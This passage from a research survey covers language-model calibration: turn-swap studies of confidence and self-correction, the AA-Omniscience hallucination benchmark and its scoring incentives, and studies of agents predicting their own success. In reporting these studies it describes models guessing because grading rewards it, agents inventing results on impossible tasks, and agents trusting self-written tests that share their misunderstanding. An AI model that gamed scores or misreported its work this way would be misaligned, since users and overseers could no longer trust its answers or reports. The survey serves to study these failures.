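The paper's headline figure, "up to 26%" higher confidence, matches the six-model average on the seven-step scale, but the gap on that scale varied widely between models. It was 46 points for Qwen3 30B and 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. The gap also averaged 8 to 20 points, depending on the test and the method, on GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and a version of MMLU without listed options. For GPT-5.2, the one proprietary model in the study, it was 8 to 22 points on MMLU.

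Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. With the answers in the assistant's turn, the total averaged about 198% to 315%, depending on the method. With the answers in the user's turn, it averaged 135% to 243%, which is better but still much too high.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend copying a model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This requires no training, and on the seven-step scale it halves the calibration error. But the Brier scores, where lower is better, remain poor on average. Someone who knew nothing and stated 25% for every option would score 0.188. With the answer in the user's turn, the models averaged 0.208 with P(True), 0.352 with percentages and 0.181 on the scale, so only the scale did better than uniform guessing, and only slightly. Some models did much better than average,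 with both Qwen3 models scoring about 0.06 on the scale. With the answer in the assistant's turn, all three averages were far worse, between 0.30 and 0.55.

The two versions of the prompt differ in more than the position of the answer. The request for a percentage or a step on the scale uses "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so some of the gap may come from the pronoun.

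They also contrast their result with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, which would predict higher confidence in the user's answers. But the user in these prompts includes an answer without claiming to believe it, so the result is only weak evidence about how models respond to a user who insists on being right.

Another objection is that some extra confidence in one's own answers is reasonable. The post-trained models chose the right option about 73% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so if a model had chosen C, that would be evidence for C. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models implicitly rely on something like this reasoning, which misleads them on MMLU because the researchers supplied the answers. The tests without listed options partly answer the objection. The paper describes the answers in those tests as self-generated, and moving them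 to the user's turn still improved calibration on average.

### Errors that models correct only when they come from outside

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, made a similar swap but measured whether models fix an error, without asking for their confidence. Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the assistant's reply, and let the model continue. In one example, the model pointed out the mistake and gave the right answer when the user's message claimed that 1 + 1 = 3, but ended its reply without a correction when the same claim was in the assistant's turn.

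The table shows how often 14 open-weight models, none of them running as reasoning models, reached the right answer.

| Planted errors | In user's message (%) | In assistant's turn (%) | In assistant's turn, followed by "Wait" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School mathematics | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics, with errors from real model solutions | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

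Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as the share of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own turn:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

On the school mathematics problems, the averages in the table give a blind spot of 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79%. The average blind spot across all the models and tests was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

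As Tsui points out, these figures don't estimate how often models miss their own errors in ordinary use. Most of the planted errors are ones the model wouldn't have made. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' observation that models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, no matter who the errors were attributed to.

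That should lower expectations for methods that rely on the label alone. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a fresh session, so the model receives it as outside input. The paper predicts that this will remove the trigger for the blind spot but doesn't measure the blind spot itself.

Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each planted error, both when the error was in the assistant's turn and when it was in the user's message, and averaged the difference. The result is a direction in the space of activations that tracks conversational role. Subtracting this direction from the activations while the model processed an error in its own turn made them more like the activations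 for an error in the user's message.

On school mathematics, this raised Llama's accuracy from 2% to 26%, and to 31% with a stronger push. Its accuracy was 65% when the error was in the user's message. A random direction of the same size left accuracy at 2% to 3%, and pushing the opposite way brought it to about zero. The direction, computed on school mathematics alone, also worked on most of the other tests. But when the error is in the user's message, the model also responds in a new turn, so the direction could partly represent the text's position rather than its author. Tsui accepts that the experiment can't separate the two.

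Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. It barely moved the activations along the role direction, so it must work another way. Tsui suggests that in training text, "Wait" often comes just before the writer reconsiders.

Training also shrank the blind spot, by 76.0% when Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained errors and corrections. Part of that reduction is an artefact of the ratio, since on two of the three tests the model also became worse at fixing errors in the user's message. But on school mathematics, its accuracy at fixing errors in its own turn rose from 2% to 36%, even though over 98% of the training examples weren't about mathematics.

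### Data, reward and role

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data. In the ordinary post-training datasets Tsui examined, the median example contains no words like "Wait" or "However" that mark a correction. In two datasets of text generated by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. People who write or choose model replies prefer polished ones, so the training data rarely includes an assistant changing its mind partway through a reply. The fine-tuning result is direct evidence for this explanation, and reasoning models show little or no blind spot.

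However, a lack of examples can't fully explain the failure to self-correct. Qwen3 models use the same parameters in their "thinking" and "non-thinking" modes, yet Qwen3 14B reached the right answer in 84% of cases with thinking on and 12% with it off. The model had clearly learned to correct itself, but it did so mostly in the mode where its training had made this normal.

Reward is a better explanation for general overconfidence. Suppose that 70% of good replies to some question give answer A. A model trained to imitate those replies does best by giving A a probability of 70%, for much the same reason that the Brier score rewards honesty. A model trained to maximise its average reward does best by answering A every time. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes overconfidence to this narrowing, which it calls preference collapse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues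 also cite work in which the models that score replies during training favoured confident ones whether or not they were correct. (Benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer add an incentive to guess, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes.)

Two studies compare how imitation training and reward-based or preference-based training affect calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested three versions of Mistral 7B. The version trained on people's preferences was significantly miscalibrated, and both the base model and a version trained only to imitate example replies were better calibrated. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), imitation training cut the calibration error of Qwen3 4B from 0.163 to 0.034, while two reward-based or preference-based methods made confidence less reliable. Imitation training may still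 harm calibration in some cases, since earlier work that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite found that instruction tuning and synthetic training data do.

But a reward for sounding sure should raise confidence in an answer wherever it appears, so it doesn't explain why confidence falls when the same answer moves to the user's turn. To show that drop, the model must have learned something about the two roles. Tsui's steering experiment supports this because it changed the model's behaviour without changing the text. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) looks for the cause in token-by-token generation. That may contribute, but the models being tested didn't generate the planted errors, and they treated the same words differently in the two turns.

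*Who Flips?* (2026) separates authorship from position by giving seven models an argument against an answer, either with no source named or with a note attributing it to the model itself. Every model changed its answer more often when the argument was attributed to it, by 7.1 points on average, though the difference was under a point for two models. Models seem to give extra weight to text labelled as their own even when it argues for a change, so the effect isn't just stubbornness about an earlier answer.

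The table of calibration errors suggests that the user label lowers the post-trained models' confidence by more than the assistant label raises it. Without any template, the models were almost as overconfident as they were about answers in the assistant's turn. Calibration changed much more when the answer was in the user's turn. The learned role is usually described as "the assistant is right", but that seems to explain at most half of the effect. One possible reason for the difference is that post-training includes many conversations in which an assistant corrects a user, which would teach a model to check the user's claims without teaching it to check its own.

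A cleaner test of the reward explanation would be to repeat the turn swap on imitation-trained and preference-trained versions of the same model. If the gap were already present after imitation training, reward could not be its original cause. Neither Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues nor Tsui made this comparison.

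## AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises wrong guesses

Most benchmarks give models an incentive to guess. To counter this, the testing company Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience in November 2025, which subtracts a point for every wrong answer but nothing for "I don't know". Models only choose whether to answer and don't state a probability, so the test measures their confidence very coarsely.

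*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system using GPT-5 wrote the questions from reference works and official documentation. It tried them on models from several companies to check that they were hard, and revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. Because of this filtering, a model loses no points by accepting every question as framed, so the benchmark tests self-knowledge only on questions whose framing is sound.

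The models answer from memory, without web search or documents. The prompt asks for just the answer and states that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Another language model grades each reply. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A reply of 28.0 is incorrect, 25 is partially correct because it isn't precise enough, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

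### Accuracy, hallucination rate and index

Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The benchmark's three figures are:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. A partially correct answer counts the same as an abstention in all three formulas.

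In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest index (now called the net score), 67. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, 12%. The remaining 9% are abstentions and partial answers, so the hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be between 51% and 63%.

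The same calculation nearly reproduces a published hallucination rate. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% accuracy and an index of 4.8, which implies 31.2% wrong answers and a hallucination rate of 49%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives 48%, and rounding can explain the difference.

The model with the highest accuracy gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon, run at its medium setting, does so for only 4% of such questions, the lowest rate on the current list, but it is less accurate than Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, at different settings, and the lowest of them is 64. Carbon's net score is therefore at most 64, which, with a 4% hallucination rate, means its accuracy is at most about 65%. At that accuracy, it would answer 65 of every 100 questions correctly and one or two wrongly,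 and would abstain or answer partially on the other 33 or 34.

The table breaks down six other models' results in the same way. Each model's number of wrong answers follows from its accuracy and either its index or its hallucination rate.

| Model | Right (per 100) | Wrong (per 100) | Partial or no answer (per 100) | Index | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 26 |
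| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | just above 0 | 64 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 43 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered equally many questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but still got a higher index, because it usually abstained instead of answering incorrectly.

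### The rise since November 2025

Only three of the 36 models in the first round scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's, so it must have answered about 40% of the questions wrongly and abstained on very few. By June 2026 the record had gone from 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 40, for Claude Fable 5, mostly through higher accuracy, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported. A later list from Artificial Analysis puts Fable 5 at 43. (Anthropic passes some safety-flagged requests from Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a few of the answers aren't Fable's own.)

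Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version, so the changes probably don't explain Fable 5.2's 67.

Most of the improvement came from greater knowledge. Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5 took the same version of the test, and the newer model got 29 more questions right per 100 and about 9 fewer wrong. Yet its hallucination rate was 63%, higher than the older model's 48%.

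This doesn't necessarily mean that Fable 5 is worse at recognising its own ignorance, because the hallucination rate is a poor way to compare models that know very different amounts. Suppose Claude 4.1 Opus had learned the answers to 20 of the 33 questions per 100 that it left unanswered, and nothing else had changed. It would still make 31 errors, and its index would rise from 5 to 25. But its hallucination rate would rise from 48% to 70%, because those errors would be divided by 44 questions instead of 64.

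This quirk also affects the company's overall ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it now leaves unanswered, its index score would fall slightly. It would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose 0.14 points because its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

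### Errors from pretraining alone

Jackson and colleagues designed their index in response to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. The paper argues that base models produce false statements for statistical reasons, and that incentives keep post-training from getting rid of them.

The statistical part assumes that the training text contains no errors. Some facts are still arbitrary, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous. A base model learns that certain kinds of text state a date of birth, so it produces dates about as often as the text does. If it has never seen the person's birthday, the date it produces has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

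To make this general, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. In the recognition test, half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are false ones drawn at random. Any language model can take this test if it accepts a statement whenever it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The share of false statements among those it writes then has a lower bound:

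$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how often the model writes a statement with that statement's weight in the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it writes that statement with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is twice the statement's weight in the test. Any valid statements it rejects lie below the cut-off. When $\delta$ is small, the model writes statements from below the cut-off about as often as they occur in real text. Most of those it writes are false, because the valid ones are so few compared with the false ones that they can receive very little of that probability.

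For arbitrary facts, a base model's error rate should be at least about the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result builds on a method by Alan Turing that uses the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next thing will be new. The exact theorem subtracts corrections that total about two percentage points for 100 million training examples if $\delta$ is zero.

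A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration of the probabilities a model assigns to text, not of its stated confidence. Ordinary pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large $\delta$, because it no longer imitates the training text. The theorem therefore does not settle whether post-training can remove the errors.

How often a fact appears in the training data doesn't explain every error, either. Models often invent references to books and articles, even though the titles of published works tend to appear many times. The 2026 *Nature* version of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* suggests that neural networks may be a poor way to store such details.

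### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain rather than guess, but many models still guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Their explanation is that the usual way of grading makes guessing the best strategy. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. A model with a chance $p$ of being right can expect to score

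$$p - (1-p)L$$

if it answers. This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, $L$ is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. A model that guesses 1,000 birthdays at random will get about three right and lose no points for the rest.

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, set $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

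$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2.) AA-Omniscience has a penalty of 1, so the best strategy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit. They also describe a case where the model that gave more wrong answers scored higher on accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and had an error rate of over three quarters, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

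The *Nature* version tests how grading affects whether a simple safeguard is worth using. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. The table gives average scores out of 100. The last four columns include a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and in the last two the prompt also stated the scoring rule.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Penalised score | Penalised score with safeguard | Rule stated | Rule stated, with safeguard |
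|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would leave it out, but it raised every score when wrong answers were penalised. Stating the rule in the prompt also helped, especially for Grok 4, which suggests that some wrong answers came from a willingness to guess that a sentence in the prompt can reduce. But at the higher stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Tests of stated probabilities show the same kind of overconfidence.

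The algebra shows how to get the best score on a test, but not that developers train models this way. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do so indirectly, by choosing data, architectures and algorithms based on benchmark results. The change in Google's models fits this explanation. Gemini 3 Pro almost always guessed when it didn't know the answer. About a year later, when a public benchmark that penalises wrong guesses was in use, Gemini 4 Carbon almost never did. But much else changed between the two models, so this evidence is only suggestive.

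### Policy and self-knowledge

Whether a model abstains depends on how likely it thinks it is to be right and how sure it must be before it will answer. AA-Omniscience measures the two together, so models with equally good self-models can get different scores solely because their thresholds for answering differ. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and the same perfectly calibrated confidence, and are 90% sure on 50 questions and 20% sure on another 50. The first model answers every question and gets 55 right and 45 wrong, for an index of 10 and a hallucination rate of 100%. The second answers only when it is more than 50% sure and gets 45 right and 5 wrong, for an index of 40 and a hallucination rate of 9%.

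Kalai and colleagues propose a way to separate these, called behavioural calibration. The tester puts a confidence threshold in the instructions, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident", and repeats the test with different thresholds. As the threshold rises, a model with a good self-model should answer fewer questions, and mostly drop the ones it would have got wrong. The two imaginary models would give the same results on this test if both followed the instructions.

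A model can have a low hallucination rate without self-knowledge. Suppose a model answers one question in ten, chosen at random, and is right half the time. Out of 100 questions, it gets 5 right and 5 wrong and leaves 90 unanswered, so its hallucination rate is 5%, close to Gemini 4 Carbon's 4%. Very small models also have low rates. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest on the mid-2026 list, 1%, and LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest on the current one, 8%. Carbon's rate is impressive only to the extent that its accuracy is high.

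The index handles refusals better, because a model that never answers scores zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero would have ranked fourth out of 36 in November 2025, though no model they tested abstained on more than 58% of the questions. The leader now scores 67, so refusing every question is no longer competitive.

The choice of penalty also affects which model comes out ahead. With a penalty of $L$, Claude Fable 5.2 would score $79 - 12L$, and Gemini 4 Carbon, if its accuracy is at the 65% ceiling, would score about $65 - 1.4L$. Fable wins at a penalty of 1, but the two are level at about 1.3. At a penalty of 3, Carbon would lead by 61 to 43, and at 9 by 52 to −29. If Carbon's accuracy is below the ceiling, it would need a larger penalty to overtake. (Both models might also abstain more if the instructions stated a higher penalty.)

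No single penalty is right for every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of the test might subtract only half a point for a wrong answer, so that a model would gain on average by answering whenever its confidence was above one third. Stating the penalty in the prompt lets it vary by use, but people rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be before it answers, so the model usually has to judge from the request how much a mistake would matter.

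## Agents asked to predict their own success

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. If it attempts a task beyond its ability, it can waste hours of computing or break a user's files before anyone notices. So it matters whether an agent can estimate its chance of success before it starts, and whether the estimate improves as it works. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested both on programming tasks, with models from 2024 and 2025.

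The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. The researchers showed the model a task, told it not to write a solution, and asked how likely it was to get the task right in one attempt. They also warned that a later failure would be a "very costly mistake". The model then attempted the task in a separate conversation. The researchers switched off extended reasoning in the models that have it, because these models could otherwise solve the task in their hidden reasoning and report their confidence in a finished answer.

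Despite the warning, every Llama, GPT and Claude model was overconfident. Most models' predictions were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. Newer and larger Llama and GPT models were no less overconfident and no better at making this distinction. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve too, though most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

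### Nine contracts in a row

In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. It could decline each contract, or accept it and either earn 1 dollar for correct code or lose 1 dollar for incorrect code. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation.

To give every model a 50% chance on every contract, Barkan and colleagues used only the 271 tasks that all the models had solved and the 193 that all of them had failed. A series of nine can mix solvable and unsolvable tasks in $2^9 = 512$ ways, and each model went through all 512. (For two models released later, the researchers swapped out the tasks that no longer fitted.)

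Let $a$ be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and $b$ the share of unsolvable ones. Its average profit per contract, in dollars, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,(-1) = \frac{a-b}{2}$$

A model earns nothing on average if it accepts every contract ($a = b = 1$), declines every contract, or accepts at random. A model with perfect self-knowledge has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and earns 50 cents a contract.

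All the models solved the same tasks and failed the same ones, so a model could predict its own success accurately just by knowing what is hard for language models in general. The experiment has no check for this like the one Kadavath and colleagues made for P(IK).

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from failure and earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, so general ability only roughly predicted which models would learn. All the models stayed overconfident. Even on the ninth contract, each model put its chance of success above 50% on average, although it could complete only half the tasks.

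The models that learned did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, which is the ideal rate, but its AUROC had not improved. Accepting fewer contracts can raise profits as long as the model already has some ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model accepts 99% of solvable contracts and 90% of unsolvable ones, for a profit of 4.5 cents per contract offered. If it raises its threshold and accepts 70% and 30% instead, it earns 20 cents per contract offered, though it ranks the tasks exactly as before.

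The models also had a lot of help, because the instructions told them that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident". But a model that declined a contract never learned whether it could have done the work, so it had no way to discover that it had become too cautious.

### Rational decisions from inflated estimates

A model could lose money because its estimates are wrong or because it ignores them. To distinguish between these causes, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by the model's total profit so far, $w$, and found the confidence threshold that best predicted its decisions in each group. Almost all the decisions were consistent with these thresholds.

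At its threshold $p_T$, a rational model is indifferent between accepting and declining. If $u(w)$ is the value it places on a total profit of $w$, then

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Suppose a model with no profit yet accepts only when its stated probability of success is above 80%. Setting $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$ gives $0.8 + 0.2\,u(-1) = 0$, so $u(-1) = -4$. The model acts as if losing a dollar is four times as bad as gaining one is good. Repeating the calculation at other profit levels gives the whole curve. All the models preferred more money to less and were averse to risk. The researchers conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated estimates, and that poor results came from the estimates.

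I would expect some of this consistency from the format alone, since the model had to write its percentage immediately before its decision. 

The high thresholds could also arise if a model treated its own percentages as inflated, even if it were not especially averse to losses. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Confidence that rises during the work

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported fault in a real software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed through their tasks. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates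 to improve as the models gained experience with their tasks.

The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. But their confidence also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail, and by the later steps their AUROC had dropped below its starting value.

The experiment doesn't establish why confidence rose on failing tasks, but a likely reason is that the agent can't see the hidden tests that decide whether its repair is correct. It sees only its own work: a plausible diagnosis, an edit that runs, and perhaps a test it wrote itself. If it has misunderstood the fault, its own test will probably contain the same misunderstanding and pass, so each step looks like progress.

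In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They gave 100 harder tasks, from SWE-bench Pro, to GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A second copy of each model, which could read files but not run code, estimated the chance that the run would succeed. Between the quarter and three-quarter marks of a run, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, GPT's from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. The drop was nearly useless for predicting success, because estimates fell about as much on successful runs as on failed ones.

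The studies differ partly in who did the rating. The Sonnet agents rated their own work in their own conversation, while the second copy read a transcript as outside material. From Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' turn swap, we would expect lower confidence in the second case. However, the second copy was also told to look for signs of confusion, and the models and tasks were different, so the change of role is only one possible cause.

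### Before the work, after it, and looking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates before and after the work. They used one review prompt to ask whether the finished code was correct, and another to tell the model to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Actual success (%) | Estimate before (%) | Estimate after (%) | Estimate after bug search (%) | AUROC before / after / bug search |
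|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35 | 70 | 73 | 61 | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 77 | 62 | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 61 | 47 | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

For all three models, the estimate made before the work separated successes from failures better than the ordinary review did, even though the reviewer could see the finished code. With 100 tasks per model, none of these differences is statistically significant, so their consistent direction is only suggestive. The researchers think that plausible code distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, a model gave itself a 45% chance of adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, because it might not know the exact name of an internal option. After seeing the finished code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

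The bug search gave the lowest calibration error for every model, at about twice the cost of an ordinary review. GPT lowered its estimates by nearly the same amount on correct code (11 points) and incorrect code (12 points), a correction that anyone with a record of past results could make by subtracting a fixed amount. Gemini lowered its estimates by 18 points on incorrect code and 5 on correct code, and Claude by 16 and 8. These differences may mean that the bug search helped both models tell correct code from incorrect code, but they could also be due to chance.

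Even with the bug search, the Brier scores were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, all worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always predicting a 50% chance of success. Asking several models didn't help either. Before attempting the tasks, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of them, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Reviews can work much better on other kinds of task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web. The models' confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the final step, but the AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through. Often the agents dropped one line of search and started another, so their early confidence was about a path they later abandoned. Final confidence may have been so much more useful here than on coding tasks because a research agent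 can check a candidate answer against the clues in the question, whereas a coding agent can't see the hidden tests.

All these studies rely on prompting. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a 2026 paper on outcome-grounded confidence, instead trains the agent to estimate its chance of eventual success at every step.

### Combined skills and known weaknesses

Real tasks usually need several skills. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting the statistics right and a 70% chance of getting the law right, and the two are independent, its chance of getting both right is 56%. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) asked 16 models to predict their success on 112 tasks that each combined two of eight subject areas. Every model had an average confidence above 73% and an accuracy below 54%.

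Wang also reports an index, ranging from 0.43 to 0.76, of how much worse the predictions were on combined tasks than on single subjects. The plain gap of at least 19 points is easier to interpret, because the index averages the absolute distance between prediction and result on each task. Even a calibrated model that predicts 50% is always 0.5 away from a result of 0 or 1.

Another part of MIRROR tested whether models take their weaknesses into account when choosing to answer a question, use a tool or pass the question on. A subject counted as weak if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. A confident failure was a wrong answer the model gave in a weak subject without using a tool or passing the question on.

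Models failed this way on 60.0% of questions in their weak subjects. Showing them their own test scores left the rate almost unchanged, at 60.5%. Adding an instruction to act on the scores lowered it to 51.4%. When an outside program used the scores to decide which questions the models had to pass on, the rate fell to 14.3%.

That last drop is partly a matter of definition, because a question that the model passes on can't count as a confident failure. The model would not have failed nearly 39% of the questions it had to pass on. The benefit of passing depends on how accurate the helper is. With a helper that was right half the time, the share of successes rose from 37% to 48%, and Wang calculates that a helper that was right 80% of the time would raise it to 62%. Most of the models were open-weight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only proprietary frontier model.

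A newer model has a similar gap. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 command-line tasks that it could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84% of the tasks, but it also stopped, gave the right reason and avoided inventing a result in only 41%. The agent noticed that the task's assumption was false but failed to act on what it had noticed, so this gap isn't frame-blindness.

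Chen and colleagues then searched for better instructions and control software around the model, which raised the score from 45% to 94% on the same tasks. In a separate set of customer-service tasks, a search that rewarded only stopping did not transfer to new tasks. The score stayed at 25% on impossible tasks, and the success rate fell from 59% to 28% on possible ones.

### Results on models from the second half of 2026

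Agents are still overconfident when they predict their success before starting a task. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) applied Barkan and colleagues' method to two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, was overconfident by 13 points on one set and 15 on the other, and two small models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

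As with the Dunning-Kruger results, some of the difference from earlier models may come from greater ability rather than better self-knowledge. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 73% of the easier tasks, and its Brier score of 0.21 was slightly worse than the roughly 0.20 it would have scored by predicting 73% for every task. Greater ability also doesn't guarantee better calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a September 2026 study, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than a 32-billion-parameter model but had twice its calibration error.

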